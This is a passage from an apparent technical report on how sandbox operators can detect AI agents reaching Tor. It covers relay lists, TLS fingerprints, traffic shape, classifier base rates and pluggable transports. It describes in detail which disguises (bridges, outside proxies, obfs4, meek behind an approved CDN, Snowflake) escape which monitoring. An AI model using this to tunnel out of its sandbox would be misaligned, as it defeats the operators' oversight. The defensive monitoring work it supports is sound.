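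#### A relay that joined an hour ago

A list downloaded at 13:30 would not contain a relay that first appeared in the 14:00 consensus. This gap matters less because a relay that is one hour old can't have the Guard flag, so a client with default settings would not choose it as its first relay.

A match with such a relay therefore needs another explanation. Someone may have configured the client to use that particular relay, or the sandbox may be running a relay itself. The matched relay may also be an old one at a new address, since a relay that moves keeps its identity key and can keep its record with the authorities. The date in Onionoo when the relay was first seen shows whether it is an old one.

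A client's first connection may also go to a relay without the Guard flag, because a client with no saved directory starts with a fallback directory mirror, which need not be a guard. On 16 November, the Consensus Health page listed 193 of these mirrors as running and five as missing. A connection to one of the missing five might not match any recent consensus, but the operator can match it by adding the fallback addresses in Tor's source code to its list. Even without those addresses, the operator can usually detect the client later, because a client that starts successfully then connects to a guard.

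### Connections that the lists don't cover

Even an up-to-date list does not include bridges. CollecTor publishes data about them only after the Tor Project has removed anything that could identify them, since publishing their addresses "would defeat the purpose of making bridges hard to enumerate for censors". One published file shows how users get each bridge's address (for example by email or Telegram), which disguised transport the bridge uses, and whether it works. The file contains a hash of each bridge's fingerprint instead of the fingerprint itself, and no IP addresses. Onionoo also identifies bridges only by their hashed fingerprints. An operator can therefore use these sources to learn about bridges in general, but not to check whether a particular address is one.

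Address matching also fails if the agent sends its Tor traffic through a proxy first. The sandbox then connects to the proxy, which connects to the guard, so the operator's flow log contains only the proxy's address. That address could belong to a commercial VPN or a rented server.

The same thing can happen inside the operator's own network if all sandboxes have to go through a company proxy. The flow log at the sandbox then contains only connections to that proxy. The guard's address appears only in the proxy's log, so the operator should run the comparison there.

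## Recognizing Tor by its handshake and the shape of its traffic

If a destination is on no list of relays, the operator can still examine the connection itself. A Tor connection opens with a TLS handshake that anyone on the path can partly read, and the packet sizes and timing of the encrypted traffic that follows are also visible. The handshake and the traffic's shape can each reveal an ordinary bridge, which is missing from the consensus but does not disguise its traffic. The handshake can also reveal Tor behind an outside proxy if the agent's connection to the proxy is unencrypted, because the client's opening message to the guard then crosses the gateway in readable form.

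Flow logs contain neither the handshake nor the size of individual packets, so for most of the methods below the operator needs a sensor that reads packets, such as the free network monitor Zeek, on the host or at the gateway.

### Turning a handshake into a fingerprint

The client's first message, the Client Hello, lists the TLS versions and ciphers the client supports, with the ciphers in order of preference. It also carries extensions, which include the name of the server, the mathematical groups the client can use to agree on a key, and the protocol it wants to use once the connection is encrypted (a setting known as ALPN). The server replies with a Server Hello, which contains the version and cipher it has chosen and a few extensions of its own. A TLS 1.2 server then sends its certificate unencrypted, while a TLS 1.3 server encrypts it, according to *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023),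 a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

Programs fill in the Client Hello differently, mostly because they use different TLS libraries. A TLS fingerprint condenses these differences into a short code. Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, describes the older of two common methods, JA3. It takes five items from the Client Hello (version, ciphers, extensions, elliptic curves and curve formats) and writes their code numbers in a row. One of his examples, shortened in the middle, is

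`769,47-53-...-19-4,0-10-11,23-24-25,0`

Here 769 stands for TLS 1.0, and the twelve numbers from 47 to 4 are ciphers. Extensions 0, 10 and 11 are the server name, the list of curves and the list of curve formats. The client supports three curves, 23 to 25, and one format, 0. The MD5 hash of the full line is the fingerprint, `ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5`.

JA3S does the same for the Server Hello. Althouse found that a server responds differently to different clients but always the same way to the same client, so the two codes together identify a connection better than either alone. His first example pairs the code for a standard Tor client with the code for the relay's response.

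JA3 keeps the extensions in the order sent, so it became less useful in 2023, when Chrome started shuffling them and a single browser began to produce many different codes. The newer method, JA4, sorts the ciphers and extensions first. Its standard example is `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1`, which Peakhour, a web security company, decodes in its learning pages. The first part means TLS over TCP, version 1.3, with a server name, 15 ciphers, 16 extensions and HTTP/2 as the next protocol. The second part is a shortened hash of the ciphers, and the third is one of the extensions and signature algorithms together.

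| Client Hello field | JA3 | JA4 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS version | Included | Included |
| Ciphers | In the order sent | Their number, and a hash of the sorted list |
| Extension types | In the order sent | Their number, and a hash of the sorted list |
| Groups for key agreement | In the order sent | Left out |
| Signature algorithms | Left out | Part of the last hash |
| Next protocol (ALPN) | Only that the extension is there | Abbreviated |
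| Server name | Only that the extension is there | Only whether there is one |

Because JA4 keeps the parts of its code separate, an analyst can match on some parts without the others. APNIC's post gives the example of someone who scans the internet offering only one cipher and constantly changing it. Each change produces a new JA3 code but alters only the middle part of the JA4 code, so an analyst can follow the scanner by the other two parts.

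A match can still point to the wrong program. In the same post, the attack tool Sliver and a product for managing Apple devices have identical JA4 codes because both are written in Go and use its standard TLS library. An observer can distinguish them only by their servers' responses.

### The marks Tor has lost and the ones it has kept

Early versions of Tor were easy to recognize because relays always sent two certificates and clients had an unusual cipher list, according to a draft history by a Tor Project developer who doesn't vouch for its accuracy. The developers then copied Firefox's cipher list and had the client and relay exchange their real certificates by renegotiating, which means starting a second handshake inside the first. An observer could detect the renegotiation from unencrypted record headers. It stood out even more after 2009, when a newly discovered attack led most other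 software to turn renegotiation off. In 2011, Iran blocked Tor by its Diffie-Hellman parameters, fixed numbers that the two sides use to agree on a key, and the developers switched to the ones used by the Apache web server.

In the current handshake, the distinctive part is encrypted. The relay first presents a certificate that doesn't prove its identity, then sends the certificates that do once the connection is encrypted, according to the Tor Project's *Negotiating and initializing channels*. Relays running the February 2026 release no longer support the older handshakes (the Tor Project's *[RELEASE] Tor 0.4.9.5 stable* (2026)).

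That release also updated the client's TLS 1.2 cipher list, which had become outdated, to match current Firefox. Eight months earlier, another release had replaced the library's default TLS 1.3 cipher list with the client's own, according to the Tor Project's *[RELEASE] Tor 0.4.8.17 stable* (2025). Changing one cipher completely changes a JA3 code. The Tor code in Althouse's post is older than both updates, so a rule copied from it would almost certainly miss a current client.

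A safer approach is to run the Tor client in the operator's own sandbox image and record the fingerprints it produces. One recording won't be enough, because the Client Hello also depends on the TLS library. With OpenSSL 3.5 or later, the client also supports a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. This changes the JA3 code but would not by itself change JA4, which ignores key-agreement groups. Arti, the newer implementation of Tor, is separate code and needs its own recording.

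Older clients also need to be on the list for now, because an agent that installs Tor from a Linux distribution's packages may get one. In June 2026, *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf, 2026) announced that version 0.4.8 and earlier would stop working on the network from September. The *tor daemon Changelog*, an independent digest of Tor's release notes, dates the cutoff to late October, when a change by the directory authorities made older clients shut themselves down. The developers partly reversed the change a week later, and it is unclear whether those clients can connect normally again.

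#### The certificate

A relay's certificate is still recognizable to anyone who can see it. *Deterministic TLS SNI for Channel Certificates* (Engler, 2026) shows the certificate of moria1, a directory authority, with the subject www.wazqogv7u.net and the issuer www.cdf5wqohuheupxt7l.com. Another authority's certificate has different random letters but also pairs a .net subject with a .com issuer.

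TLS 1.3 hides the server's certificate from a passive sensor, and the Tor Project plans to require TLS 1.3 soon. But the operator can still connect to the suspicious address and request the certificate, as Engler did with a standard OpenSSL command. China's censors have long used a similar method. When they notice a suspicious TLS connection, they connect to the same server to see whether a Tor relay answers. The operator should do this promptly because the server may go offline. Whoever runs the server can see the attempt.

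#### The server name

The client also makes up a random name for the server and sends it in the Client Hello, which TLS 1.3 doesn't encrypt. Neither JA3 nor JA4 records the name, so the sensor has to log it separately.

The operator can then check the name against its DNS log. A program normally looks up a website's name before connecting to it, but a Tor client doesn't need to look up a name it has just generated. A missing query can also have an innocent explanation, because some programs encrypt their lookups. The operator can therefore look up the name too. A string of random letters is very rarely a registered domain, and a successful connection that used a nonexistent name is a much better clue than a missing query.

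Engler proposes replacing the random name with the relay's 40-character fingerprint (a hash of its identity key) followed by .home.arpa, so that several servers can share one IPv4 address. The proposal was still open in June 2026. Engler argues that the change would give censors no practical advantage, because they can already download relay addresses, but concedes that it would help tools without the consensus detect Tor. If the proposal also applies to undisguised bridges, it would help an operator most there, because one text pattern would reveal connections to bridges that aren't on any list.

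### Packet sizes, timing and long connections

After the handshake, an observer sees only encrypted data, but the data still has a shape, and the best-known part of that shape is Tor's fixed-size cells. A 514-byte cell sent alone over TLS 1.3 with the usual ciphers becomes 536 bytes after TLS adds its header and authentication code. A program that passes a single character through Tor therefore sends at least 536 bytes.

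Packet lengths don't always reveal Tor's cell size. Tor may put cells into TLS records of any size or split one cell between records, according to the Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)*. During a large download, most packets are the maximum size whatever program is running, so the cell size is easiest to see when the connection carries little traffic.

Tor connections also have a distinct pattern when idle. If a client or guard has sent nothing for a random interval, by default between 1.5 and 9.5 seconds, it sends a padding cell. The Tor Project's *Connection-level padding* says this is aimed at flow logging. Many routers close a flow record once a connection has been silent for a set time of at least ten seconds, so a log of an ordinary connection shows when the user was active. A padded connection never stays silent that long, so the router keeps adding its bytes to the same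 record until a second timer runs out. According to the Tor Project's draft of the scheme, an observer then learns at most the total for a 30-minute window.

Padding makes it harder for a sandbox operator that relies on flow logs to match a Tor transfer to a particular command. For an operator with a packet sensor, the padding is a clue that the traffic is Tor, because few ordinary programs send messages of one fixed size at random intervals that never exceed 9.5 seconds. At that rate, an idle connection sends at least 379 cells an hour in each direction, or about 200 kilobytes.

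A Tor client also keeps its connections open for a long time. An old Tor Project ticket, *Clean up connection timeout logic*, describes idle clients keeping connections open for an extra hour because they build circuits in advance. On a machine that keeps its disk, the client returns to the same guards for weeks. Since a fix in June 2026, this period has been 48 to 60 days according to the *tor daemon Changelog*, about half the figure in the Monero paper.

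A long connection is only a weak sign of Tor, though. Plenty of other software keeps a connection open by sending regular signals, including remote terminals, chat services and probably the software that connects the sandbox to the operator's controller. The operator knows the controller's address and can exclude that traffic.

### What classifiers achieve

Researchers have trained machine-learning classifiers to find such patterns. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026), a paper about the smaller I2P network, reports that Abe and Goto recognized Tor with more than 95 percent accuracy from packet sizes and the gaps between packets. It also cites Chakravarty and colleagues, who found that features of whole flows worked better than packet-by-packet analysis. They were matching traffic at the two ends of a circuit, so their finding may not apply to detecting Tor.

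An operator can learn little from an accuracy of 95 percent. Accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier labels correctly, so it doesn't separate missed Tor connections from false alarms. If half the examples in a test were Tor, the classifier could have missed one Tor connection in ten and raised no false alarms, or caught every Tor connection and flagged one ordinary connection in ten. The second classifier would raise too many false alarms to be useful on a busy network.

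The score also depends on how researchers divide their data. Many cut each connection into short windows and treat each window as a separate example. If windows from one connection end up in both the training and the test data, the classifier can score well by recognizing the connection. *One task to rule them all* (2025) describes this problem in a published experiment with Flowpic, a method that turns packet sizes and times into an image. The experiment sorted traffic already known to be Tor into five categories and did not test Tor detection. The original study reported a nine-to-one split between training and test data. The later researchers considered that implausible because some categories contained as few as six connections, and moving one connection from one set to the other changed the ratio dramatically.

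They repeated the experiment with each connection's windows kept together in either the training set or the test set. This left 5,279 windows for training and 2,017 for testing, and the results were close to the published ones, so leaked windows don't explain the method's score. But with six connections in a category, the test can't have included more than a few of them, and all came from the same collection. A good result on that collection is no evidence that the method works on a different network or a later version of Tor.

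Age is a particular problem for Tor datasets. ISCXTor2016, a public dataset used in many studies, dates from 2016. In 2023, the Tor Project introduced conflux, which lets a client send one connection's data over two circuits at once. A large download may now be split between two guards, so the volume and timing of traffic on the connection to each guard differ from anything in the 2016 data.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) emphasizes realistic data splits and the errors that measurement can introduce. For a sandbox operator, a realistic test would be to train the classifier on one month's runs and test it on a later month's, with different guards and a newer Tor client. If all the Tor examples went through one guard, the classifier might learn how far away that guard is and fail on traffic through another.

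#### Guessing the website

Much of the research on Tor traffic is about website fingerprinting, a separate problem in which the connection is already known to be Tor and the goal is to work out which site the user is visiting. Websites differ in the number and size of their files, so loading each one produces a somewhat different sequence of packets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) lists the features researchers use, including packet order, bursts of data, idle periods and total duration. Hayes and Danezis identified sites with about 90 percent accuracy, according to the I2P paper.

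A high score in this research is therefore not evidence that a classifier can tell Tor from a package download. Recognizing Tor also doesn't reveal the traffic's destination. To find that, an operator will usually do better by checking the commands run in the sandbox than by using website fingerprinting, which needs sample traffic from each candidate site and gives only a probable answer.

### Ten Tor connections in a million

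Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because Tor is rare. Suppose an operator's sandboxes produce 1,000,000 flows, of which 10 are Tor, and the classifier catches 99 percent of Tor flows and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alert in 100 will be real.

In general, if *π* is the base rate (the share of flows that are Tor), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

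$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When *π* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *π*. Raising the detection rate from 99 percent to 100 percent barely changes that share, while cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 raises it to half.

| Case, per million flows | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
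| 10 Tor flows, 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The same with 100% detection | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The same with 99% detection and 5% false alarms | 9.9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| The same with 99% detection and 0.001% false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 Tor flow, 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last row assumes the operator has already found nine of the ten Tor flows by matching addresses against the consensus. That leaves one for the classifier to detect, so each alert is about ten times less likely to be real. The operator most needs a classifier for this remaining flow, which may go to a bridge, because address matching missed it.

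Counting false alarms by run instead of by flow doesn't solve the problem. If the million flows come from 1,000 runs of 1,000 flows each, and false alarms occur at random, about 63 percent of the runs will contain at least one.

Combining clues works better. Suppose the operator also checks whether the server name in each flagged connection exists, and this keeps 90 percent of the true alerts but only 1 percent of the false ones. About 9 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain, few enough to investigate by hand. The 1 percent is a guess, and it has to hold for connections the classifier has already flagged. Software that resembles Tor in one respect may well resemble it in another, so the second check may remove fewer false alerts than the operator expects.

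### Whether sandbox traffic improves the odds

Traffic from a sandbox is often less varied than traffic from an office. Thousands of machines may start from the same image, set their clocks, install many of the same packages and contact the same model. APNIC's post recommends JA4 for networks like this, where the set of applications mostly stays the same. In a network that runs only mail servers, for example, a connection with the fingerprint of a Python program would be worth investigating.

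The repetition helps most with false alarms, because in a sandbox they are unlikely to occur at random. If 950 of the 1,000 false alerts come from an update tool that every machine runs, the operator can investigate one of them and exclude the rest. That leaves about 10 true alerts and 50 false ones, so about 1 alert in 6 is true. The exclusion should apply only when both the tool's fingerprint and its usual destination match. Excluding the fingerprint alone would also hide any other program built on the same library, as with Sliver and the Apple management product.

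An operator can also generate test data that a censor or an internet provider lacks. It can replay old tasks in a fresh copy of the image, knowing that none of the traffic is Tor, and count the false alarms. Then it can run a Tor client in the same image and measure how often the detector catches the Tor traffic.

But agents are less predictable than mail servers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents that browse the web, found 21 different JA4 fingerprints among the tools it tested. A single tool could produce several, depending on the transport protocol and whether it was resuming an earlier TLS session. Fingerprints change about once a year as software updates its TLS libraries. A rule that flags every new fingerprint will fire after routine updates and whenever an agent installs unusual software.

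The range of normal traffic depends on the task. An agent that fixes bugs in one repository may contact the same few services in every run, so a long connection to an unknown address would stand out. AISI's agents, by contrast, used email, file transfers, proxies and tunnelling services. A detector trained on such runs to recognize normal traffic would have had to accept much that looks odd elsewhere, including long connections to unfamiliar servers.

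## How obfs4, meek, Snowflake and WebTunnel disguise Tor traffic

The TLS settings, invented server names and padding that reveal Tor belong to the connection between a Tor client and its first relay. A pluggable transport carries that connection inside another one. The client still makes its usual TLS handshake with the bridge, but the gateway sees only the outer connection, which looks different for each transport.

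Transports disguise traffic in two ways, which Wu, Sippe and colleagues call polymorphic and steganographic in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), following earlier work by Tschantz and colleagues. Polymorphic traffic avoids resembling anything forbidden. The transport obfs4 does this by encrypting every byte, so its traffic matches no known protocol. Steganographic traffic imitates something permitted. A meek connection looks like a visit to a large cloud service, Snowflake like a video call, and WebTunnel like a visit to an ordinary website.

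### obfs4 and random-looking traffic

An obfs4 connection is a TCP connection whose bytes look random from the first packet. It has no readable Client Hello, so there is no TLS fingerprint or server name to match, and the bridge's address isn't in the consensus. Connecting to the address doesn't reveal a Tor relay either, because an obfs4 bridge stays silent unless the client can authenticate itself. In *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues (2024) describe how developers adopted this behavior in response to such probes.

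But random bytes are unusual in a first packet. TLS and most other encrypted protocols begin with readable headers. In 2015, Wang, Dyer and colleagues, in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, used this difference to detect obfs4 from the client's first packet alone. Their test relies on Shannon entropy, which is high when many byte values occur about equally often. If a share *pᵢ* of the bytes in a string *X* have the value *i*, the entropy is

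$$H(X) = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy can't exceed 8 bits per byte, and text made only of printable characters stays below about 6.6. The test takes up to 2,048 bytes from the packet, splits them into eight-byte blocks and computes the entropy of each. Because the entropy of a block that short can't exceed 3 bits per byte, the results are compared with those of random blocks of the same length, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The connection is flagged if this comparison can't rule out randomness and the packet has at least 149 bytes, the length of the shortest opening message that obfs4 sends.

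Wang and colleagues first tried this test on the recorded openings of 5,000 connections each from obfs4, its predecessor obfs3, TLS, HTTP and SSH. Across ten random splits of the data, the test caught every obfs3 and obfs4 connection and raised at most one false alarm per split. Without the length requirement, it flagged about 23 percent of TLS openings.

Real traffic produced more errors. On about 14 million TCP connections recorded at a university between 2010 and 2014, the test flagged 36,031 (0.26 percent), all of which Wang and colleagues counted as false alarms. More than half were TLS connections, and 90 percent of those went to only 685 servers. Some of the others used RTMP, a streaming protocol whose opening message contains 1,536 random bytes. At that rate, an operator with a million connections would get about 2,600 false alerts. If 10 of the million were obfs4, roughly 1 alert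 in 260 would be real.

In a mailing-list thread named after the paper *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Winter (2015) doubted that traffic from a college campus, some of it five years old, could represent a whole country's. It doesn't represent a sandbox's traffic either. Yawning Angel (2015), who wrote obfs4, replied that the paper's result was unsurprising because obfs4's threat model explicitly excluded entropy attacks.

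#### How China blocked it

China's national firewall began blocking fully encrypted traffic with a simpler test in November 2021. Wu and colleagues worked out its rules by sending crafted packets from servers in China to their own servers in the United States and checking which ones led to a block. The firewall doesn't look for obfs4 as such. It lets a connection through if the first packet meets any of five conditions, and it may block everything else:

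- The packet averages at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 one-bits per byte (random data averages 4).
- Its first six bytes are printable characters.
- More than half of its bytes are printable.
- It contains more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It begins like TLS or HTTP.

Wu and colleagues applied the rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking any, to estimate how much innocent traffic the rules would stop. They would have blocked about 0.6 percent of the connections. The actual firewall left alone 98 percent of the 5.5 million addresses that gave a clear result. It concentrated on data centers where people rent servers, and even there it blocked only about 26 percent of the connections that failed all five conditions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the censors accepted many misses to avoid blocking innocent traffic.

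According to slides from a later talk by Wu, also titled *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, this blocking ended on 15 March 2023. That removed the best-documented obstacle to obfs4, but none of these studies measured how well obfs4 works in 2026, and a censor could turn similar rules back on at any time.

A sandbox operator may not need an entropy test. Network monitors label each connection with its protocol, and when Xue and colleagues monitored a mid-size internet provider, only about 0.6 percent of the longer connections used a protocol they could not identify. In a sandbox that runs a few known programs, any long connection in an unknown protocol is worth investigating, whether or not its bytes are random.

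### meek and domain fronting

The meek transport disguises Tor traffic as ordinary web traffic to a company that the censor doesn't want to block. The client opens a real HTTPS connection to that company's content delivery network (CDN), a service that hosts copies of many websites on machines around the world. The Client Hello names an ordinary site on the CDN, the front domain, but the encrypted HTTP request names a meek server. The CDN forwards the request to that server, which passes the traffic to a Tor bridge. This technique is called domain fronting.

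The gateway therefore sees a cloud company's address and a real website's name, often with a matching DNS query. Comparing the address with the consensus or checking whether the server name exists won't reveal the Tor traffic. But the client's TLS fingerprint can still differ from a normal browser's, and there may be only a few front domains to watch for. Wu and colleagues note that makers of censorship equipment have blocked meek by its fingerprint and server name.

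Meek traffic also has an unusual pattern because a web server normally sends data only in response to a request, so the meek client has to keep checking for new data. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the first 30 packets in each connection carried data. At least 96 percent of meek connections had fewer than 18 such packets, while 70 percent of ordinary TLS connections had more than 18. They trained decision trees on packet sizes, entropy and similar features, which detected about 98 percent of meek connections. On the university traffic, the tree for meek through Google's cloud produced 842 false positives in 14 million connections, and the one for Amazon's cloud produced 3,876.

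These trees performed much worse outside their training setting. Their average detection rate across the study's transports was 99 percent when training and test data came from the same computer and network. It fell to 52 percent when the training data came from Linux on a campus network and the test data from Windows on a home network. Swapping the two setups caused false alarms on 12 percent of ordinary connections. A sandbox operator can largely avoid this problem because its machines share one image.

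Whether meek works in 2026 depends on cloud companies as well as censors. A CDN can refuse requests whose outer and inner names differ, and it charges for bandwidth. Bocovich, Breault and colleagues (2024), in *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies*, call the cost the well-known drawback of domain fronting. Snowflake still used domain fronting in 2024, so some CDNs must have allowed it then. Snowflake needs it only for short messages.

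### Snowflake and volunteers' connections

Snowflake replaces a bridge's fixed address with a large, changing pool of volunteer-run proxies. Each proxy is temporary, can be as simple as a browser extension, and forwards traffic to a central bridge. The client reaches the proxy over WebRTC, the set of protocols browsers use for video and voice calls. Bocovich and colleagues estimated that in March 2024 Snowflake had 35,000 users at any one time and carried about 29 terabytes a day.

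The client first asks one or more STUN servers, which are public servers that tell a machine its own external address. It then sends a message of about 1,500 bytes to the broker, a central server that matches clients with proxies. Because a censor could easily block direct contact with the broker, the message always goes through a CDN by domain fronting, a public cache for web pages, or Amazon's message-queuing service. The broker sends back the details of a proxy. The client and proxy try pairs of addresses until one works, then set up encryption with DTLS, a version of TLS for UDP traffic. When the volunteer running the proxy closes the browser, the client repeats the process and continues with another proxy.

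At the gateway, a Snowflake connection looks like a brief exchange with a large cloud service, some STUN traffic, and then a UDP connection to an address that may well belong to a home. A list of proxy addresses helps little because the pool keeps changing. The sequence is more useful, particularly if it repeats with new addresses, although a real video call can produce a similar one. Snowflake also sends its data through WebRTC's data channels rather than as audio or video. Bocovich and colleagues acknowledge that systems using audio or video streams may be harder to block.

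An observer can also compute the same kinds of fingerprint from the DTLS handshake as from TLS, and Russia's censors used this in the spring of 2026. Lantern, which makes another circumvention tool, dates the start of the blocking to 30 March in a summary of user reports. Nearly all connections had succeeded from November 2025 until then, but afterwards almost every connection through a standard proxy failed. In packet captures that Lantern describes from inside Russia, all the failed connections had the same fingerprint, while one connection with a different fingerprint worked at full speed. This is good evidence that the censors were examining the handshake rather than using a list of volunteers' addresses. In *2026 March update*, Fifield (2026) notes the drop in the user graphs of Snowflake's main bridge and also tentatively attributes it to the fingerprint.

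On 16 April 2026, the Tor Project told volunteers who run standalone Snowflake proxies to update them, because the new version varies its DTLS handshake and imitates those of other software. The censors had not blocked proxies that run in browsers, which use the browser's own WebRTC code and so probably produce the same handshakes as a real call. Snowflake therefore still worked that month, but how well it worked in Russia depended on which kind of proxy the client got.

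The Tor Project fixed the problem by changing the proxies, so the distinctive message probably came from the proxy, not the client. If so, an operator that fingerprints only messages leaving the sandbox would miss it. Even a sensor that covers both directions would recognize only proxies that haven't been updated and don't run in a browser.

### WebTunnel and ordinary HTTPS

WebTunnel makes the connection to a bridge look like HTTPS traffic to a normal website. As with meek, the outer connection really is HTTPS, but it can go directly to the bridge's own web server instead of through a cloud company. An observer at the gateway sees a registered domain name and a TLS handshake with a web server. Anyone who visits the address to check it can find an ordinary website there.

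WebTunnel avoids meek's bandwidth costs but gives up the protection of a large company. A censor that learns the domain name can block one small website without many people noticing. WebTunnel therefore has to keep its domain names secret from the censor, while meek can use a well-known one.

None of the three large detection studies (Wang et al., Wu et al. and Xue et al.) tested WebTunnel, so its detectability in 2026 is the least certain of the four. The most similar system in those studies is httpt, a research design that also hides a proxy behind HTTPS. Xue et al. detected 88 percent of httpt connections by looking for a second handshake inside the encrypted connection.

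### Handshakes inside the disguise

When a browser visits an HTTPS site through a proxy, it makes a TLS handshake with the site inside the encrypted connection to the proxy. Direct connections rarely contain such a nested handshake. An observer can't read it, but its messages have typical sizes and a fixed order. The browser sends a Client Hello of 200 to 550 bytes, up to several thousand bytes come back, and a few short messages follow. Encryption changes the sizes only slightly and doesn't change the order.

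Xue and colleagues' detector looks at the first 25 packets that carry data. It records each packet's size as a number, positive if the client sent it and negative if the server did, so a connection might begin +517, −1400, −1400, +80. One test compares every run of three packets with runs from known TLS handshakes. Another adds up the sizes of packets sent in quick succession in the same direction and compares the totals in the same way. The detector flags a connection only if both tests find a match. If the disguise is itself TLS, the detector first removes the outer handshake.

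The researchers ran the detector for 30 days from 16 March 2023 at an internet provider serving more than a million users, and it processed over 110 million connections. During the test, one of their own machines visited 1,000 popular websites through 23 kinds of disguised proxy. The detector caught more than 70 percent of connections for each of the four most widely used proxy protocols, none of which is a Tor transport. It flagged only 0.054 percent of the provider's TLS connections.

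Results were worse for obfs4, which adds random amounts of padding to its packets, so Xue and colleagues had to rely mostly on packet direction instead of size. They caught 44 percent of obfs4 connections. The false-alarm rate, measured only among connections whose protocol the monitor could not identify, was 0.61 percent, or 4,482 false alarms in 30 days.

| Traffic | Clue | Share caught | False alarms |
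|---|---|---|---|
| obfs4 | Random first packet (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | 0.26% of university connections |
| Fully encrypted traffic, including obfs4 | China's five conditions (Wu and colleagues) | Not measured | 0.6% of university connections |
| meek through Google | First 30 packets (Wang and colleagues) | 98% | 0.006% of university connections |
| meek through Amazon | First 30 packets (Wang and colleagues) | 97% | 0.03% of university connections |
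| Plain proxy inside obfs4 | Nested handshake (Xue and colleagues) | 44% | 0.61% of unidentified connections |
| httpt | Nested handshake (Xue and colleagues) | 88% | 0.05% of TLS connections |
| Snowflake through standalone proxies | DTLS fingerprint (Lantern) | Nearly all | Unknown |

The 44 percent detection rate applies to a plain proxy inside obfs4, and Tor inside obfs4 could be easier or harder to detect. Tor sends many connections through a single connection, and Xue and colleagues found that this kind of mixing hides nested handshakes well. For one protocol, combining two streams reduced the detection rate from 77 to 23 percent. A censor can tolerate a low detection rate for an ordinary proxy because a browser makes hundreds of connections through it, and detecting one is enough to expose the server. A Tor client may keep a single long connection to its bridge, so a censor has far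 fewer chances to detect it.

However, mixing doesn't help when only one stream is active, as when a Tor connection starts. The first thing to pass through the transport is the Tor client's own TLS handshake with the bridge. A detector built for that handshake might do better than 44 percent, but Xue and colleagues didn't test one. It would also have to handle TLS 1.3, whose shorter handshake caused more false alarms in their tests.

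Timing is another clue, and it doesn't depend on the disguise. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) compares how long the server at the other end of the TCP connection takes to acknowledge a packet with how long the application takes to get a reply. The two times are similar on a direct connection, but a proxy acknowledges packets at once and then waits for a more distant website. According to the Circumvention Corpus, an online collection of research summaries, the method detected more than 70 percent of connections per website at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detection rate was nearly the same for nine of the ten protocols tested, with obfs4 the exception. According to the paper's slides, obfs4's random delays slowed it down and made it easier to detect, because a transport can add delay but not remove it.

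A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for the method to be useful on its own, but the delay could help sort connections that another test has already flagged. Tor sends traffic through three relays, which should make the gap between the two delays larger than with a single proxy, so the method may work better on Tor than on the proxies tested.

### What a wrongful block costs

Transports that get past national firewalls will not necessarily get past a sandbox's monitoring, because they can succeed against a censor even when it can detect them. Bocovich and colleagues describe the aim as forcing the censor to choose between blocking too much and blocking too little. A country that blocks a large CDN to stop meek also cuts off banks, shops and government services that use the CDN.

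The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged connection really is disguised Tor, *L* the loss from letting such a connection through, and *C* the cost of blocking an innocent one. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

In the obfs4 example above, *p* was about 1 in 260, or 0.4 percent. Suppose a censor considers a missed connection ten times as bad as a wrongful block. It should block only when *p* is above 9 percent, so it would allow these connections. An operator that considers a miss a thousand times as bad should block whenever *p* is above 0.1 percent, so it would block them all. These ratios are invented, but they show how the same detector can be useless to a censor and good enough for an operator.

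A censor also usually faces a much lower *p*. Wang and colleagues give the example of a country where one connection in a billion is disguised and a detector catches 99 percent of those while flagging 1 percent of the rest. Only about one flagged connection in ten million would actually be disguised. With so many false positives possible, it makes sense that China applies its rules to a few address ranges, and to a quarter of the connections there.

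Some governments are willing to block legitimate traffic, and transports can't rely on the harm from wrongful blocking to deter them. Wang and colleagues mention that Iran has at times blocked or slowed all TLS connections. *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports that after invading Ukraine, Russia completely blocked international connections over QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic. Fifield's update describes an internet shutdown in Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

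Blocking a legitimate connection by mistake does little harm in many sandboxes. An agent that fixes bugs in a code repository needs to reach the repository, a package mirror and its model's API. If the firewall wrongly blocks something else, the operator can check the log, approve the destination and rerun the task. Such an operator can use default-deny egress, which blocks everything outside an approved list, including transports that no detector recognizes. A meek connection could still get through if its front domain is on the list, so approving an entire CDN leaves a gap.

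| Transport | What the operator would block | Cost when the agent fixes bugs in one repository | Cost when tasks need the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| obfs4 | Connections in no recognized protocol | Almost none | Some tools with protocols of their own |
| meek | The front domain or its whole CDN | Possibly package downloads | Many unrelated websites |
| Snowflake | STUN, and UDP other than DNS and time queries | Almost none | Calls, games and some testing tools |
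| WebTunnel | Websites not on an approved list | Little | Most of the web |

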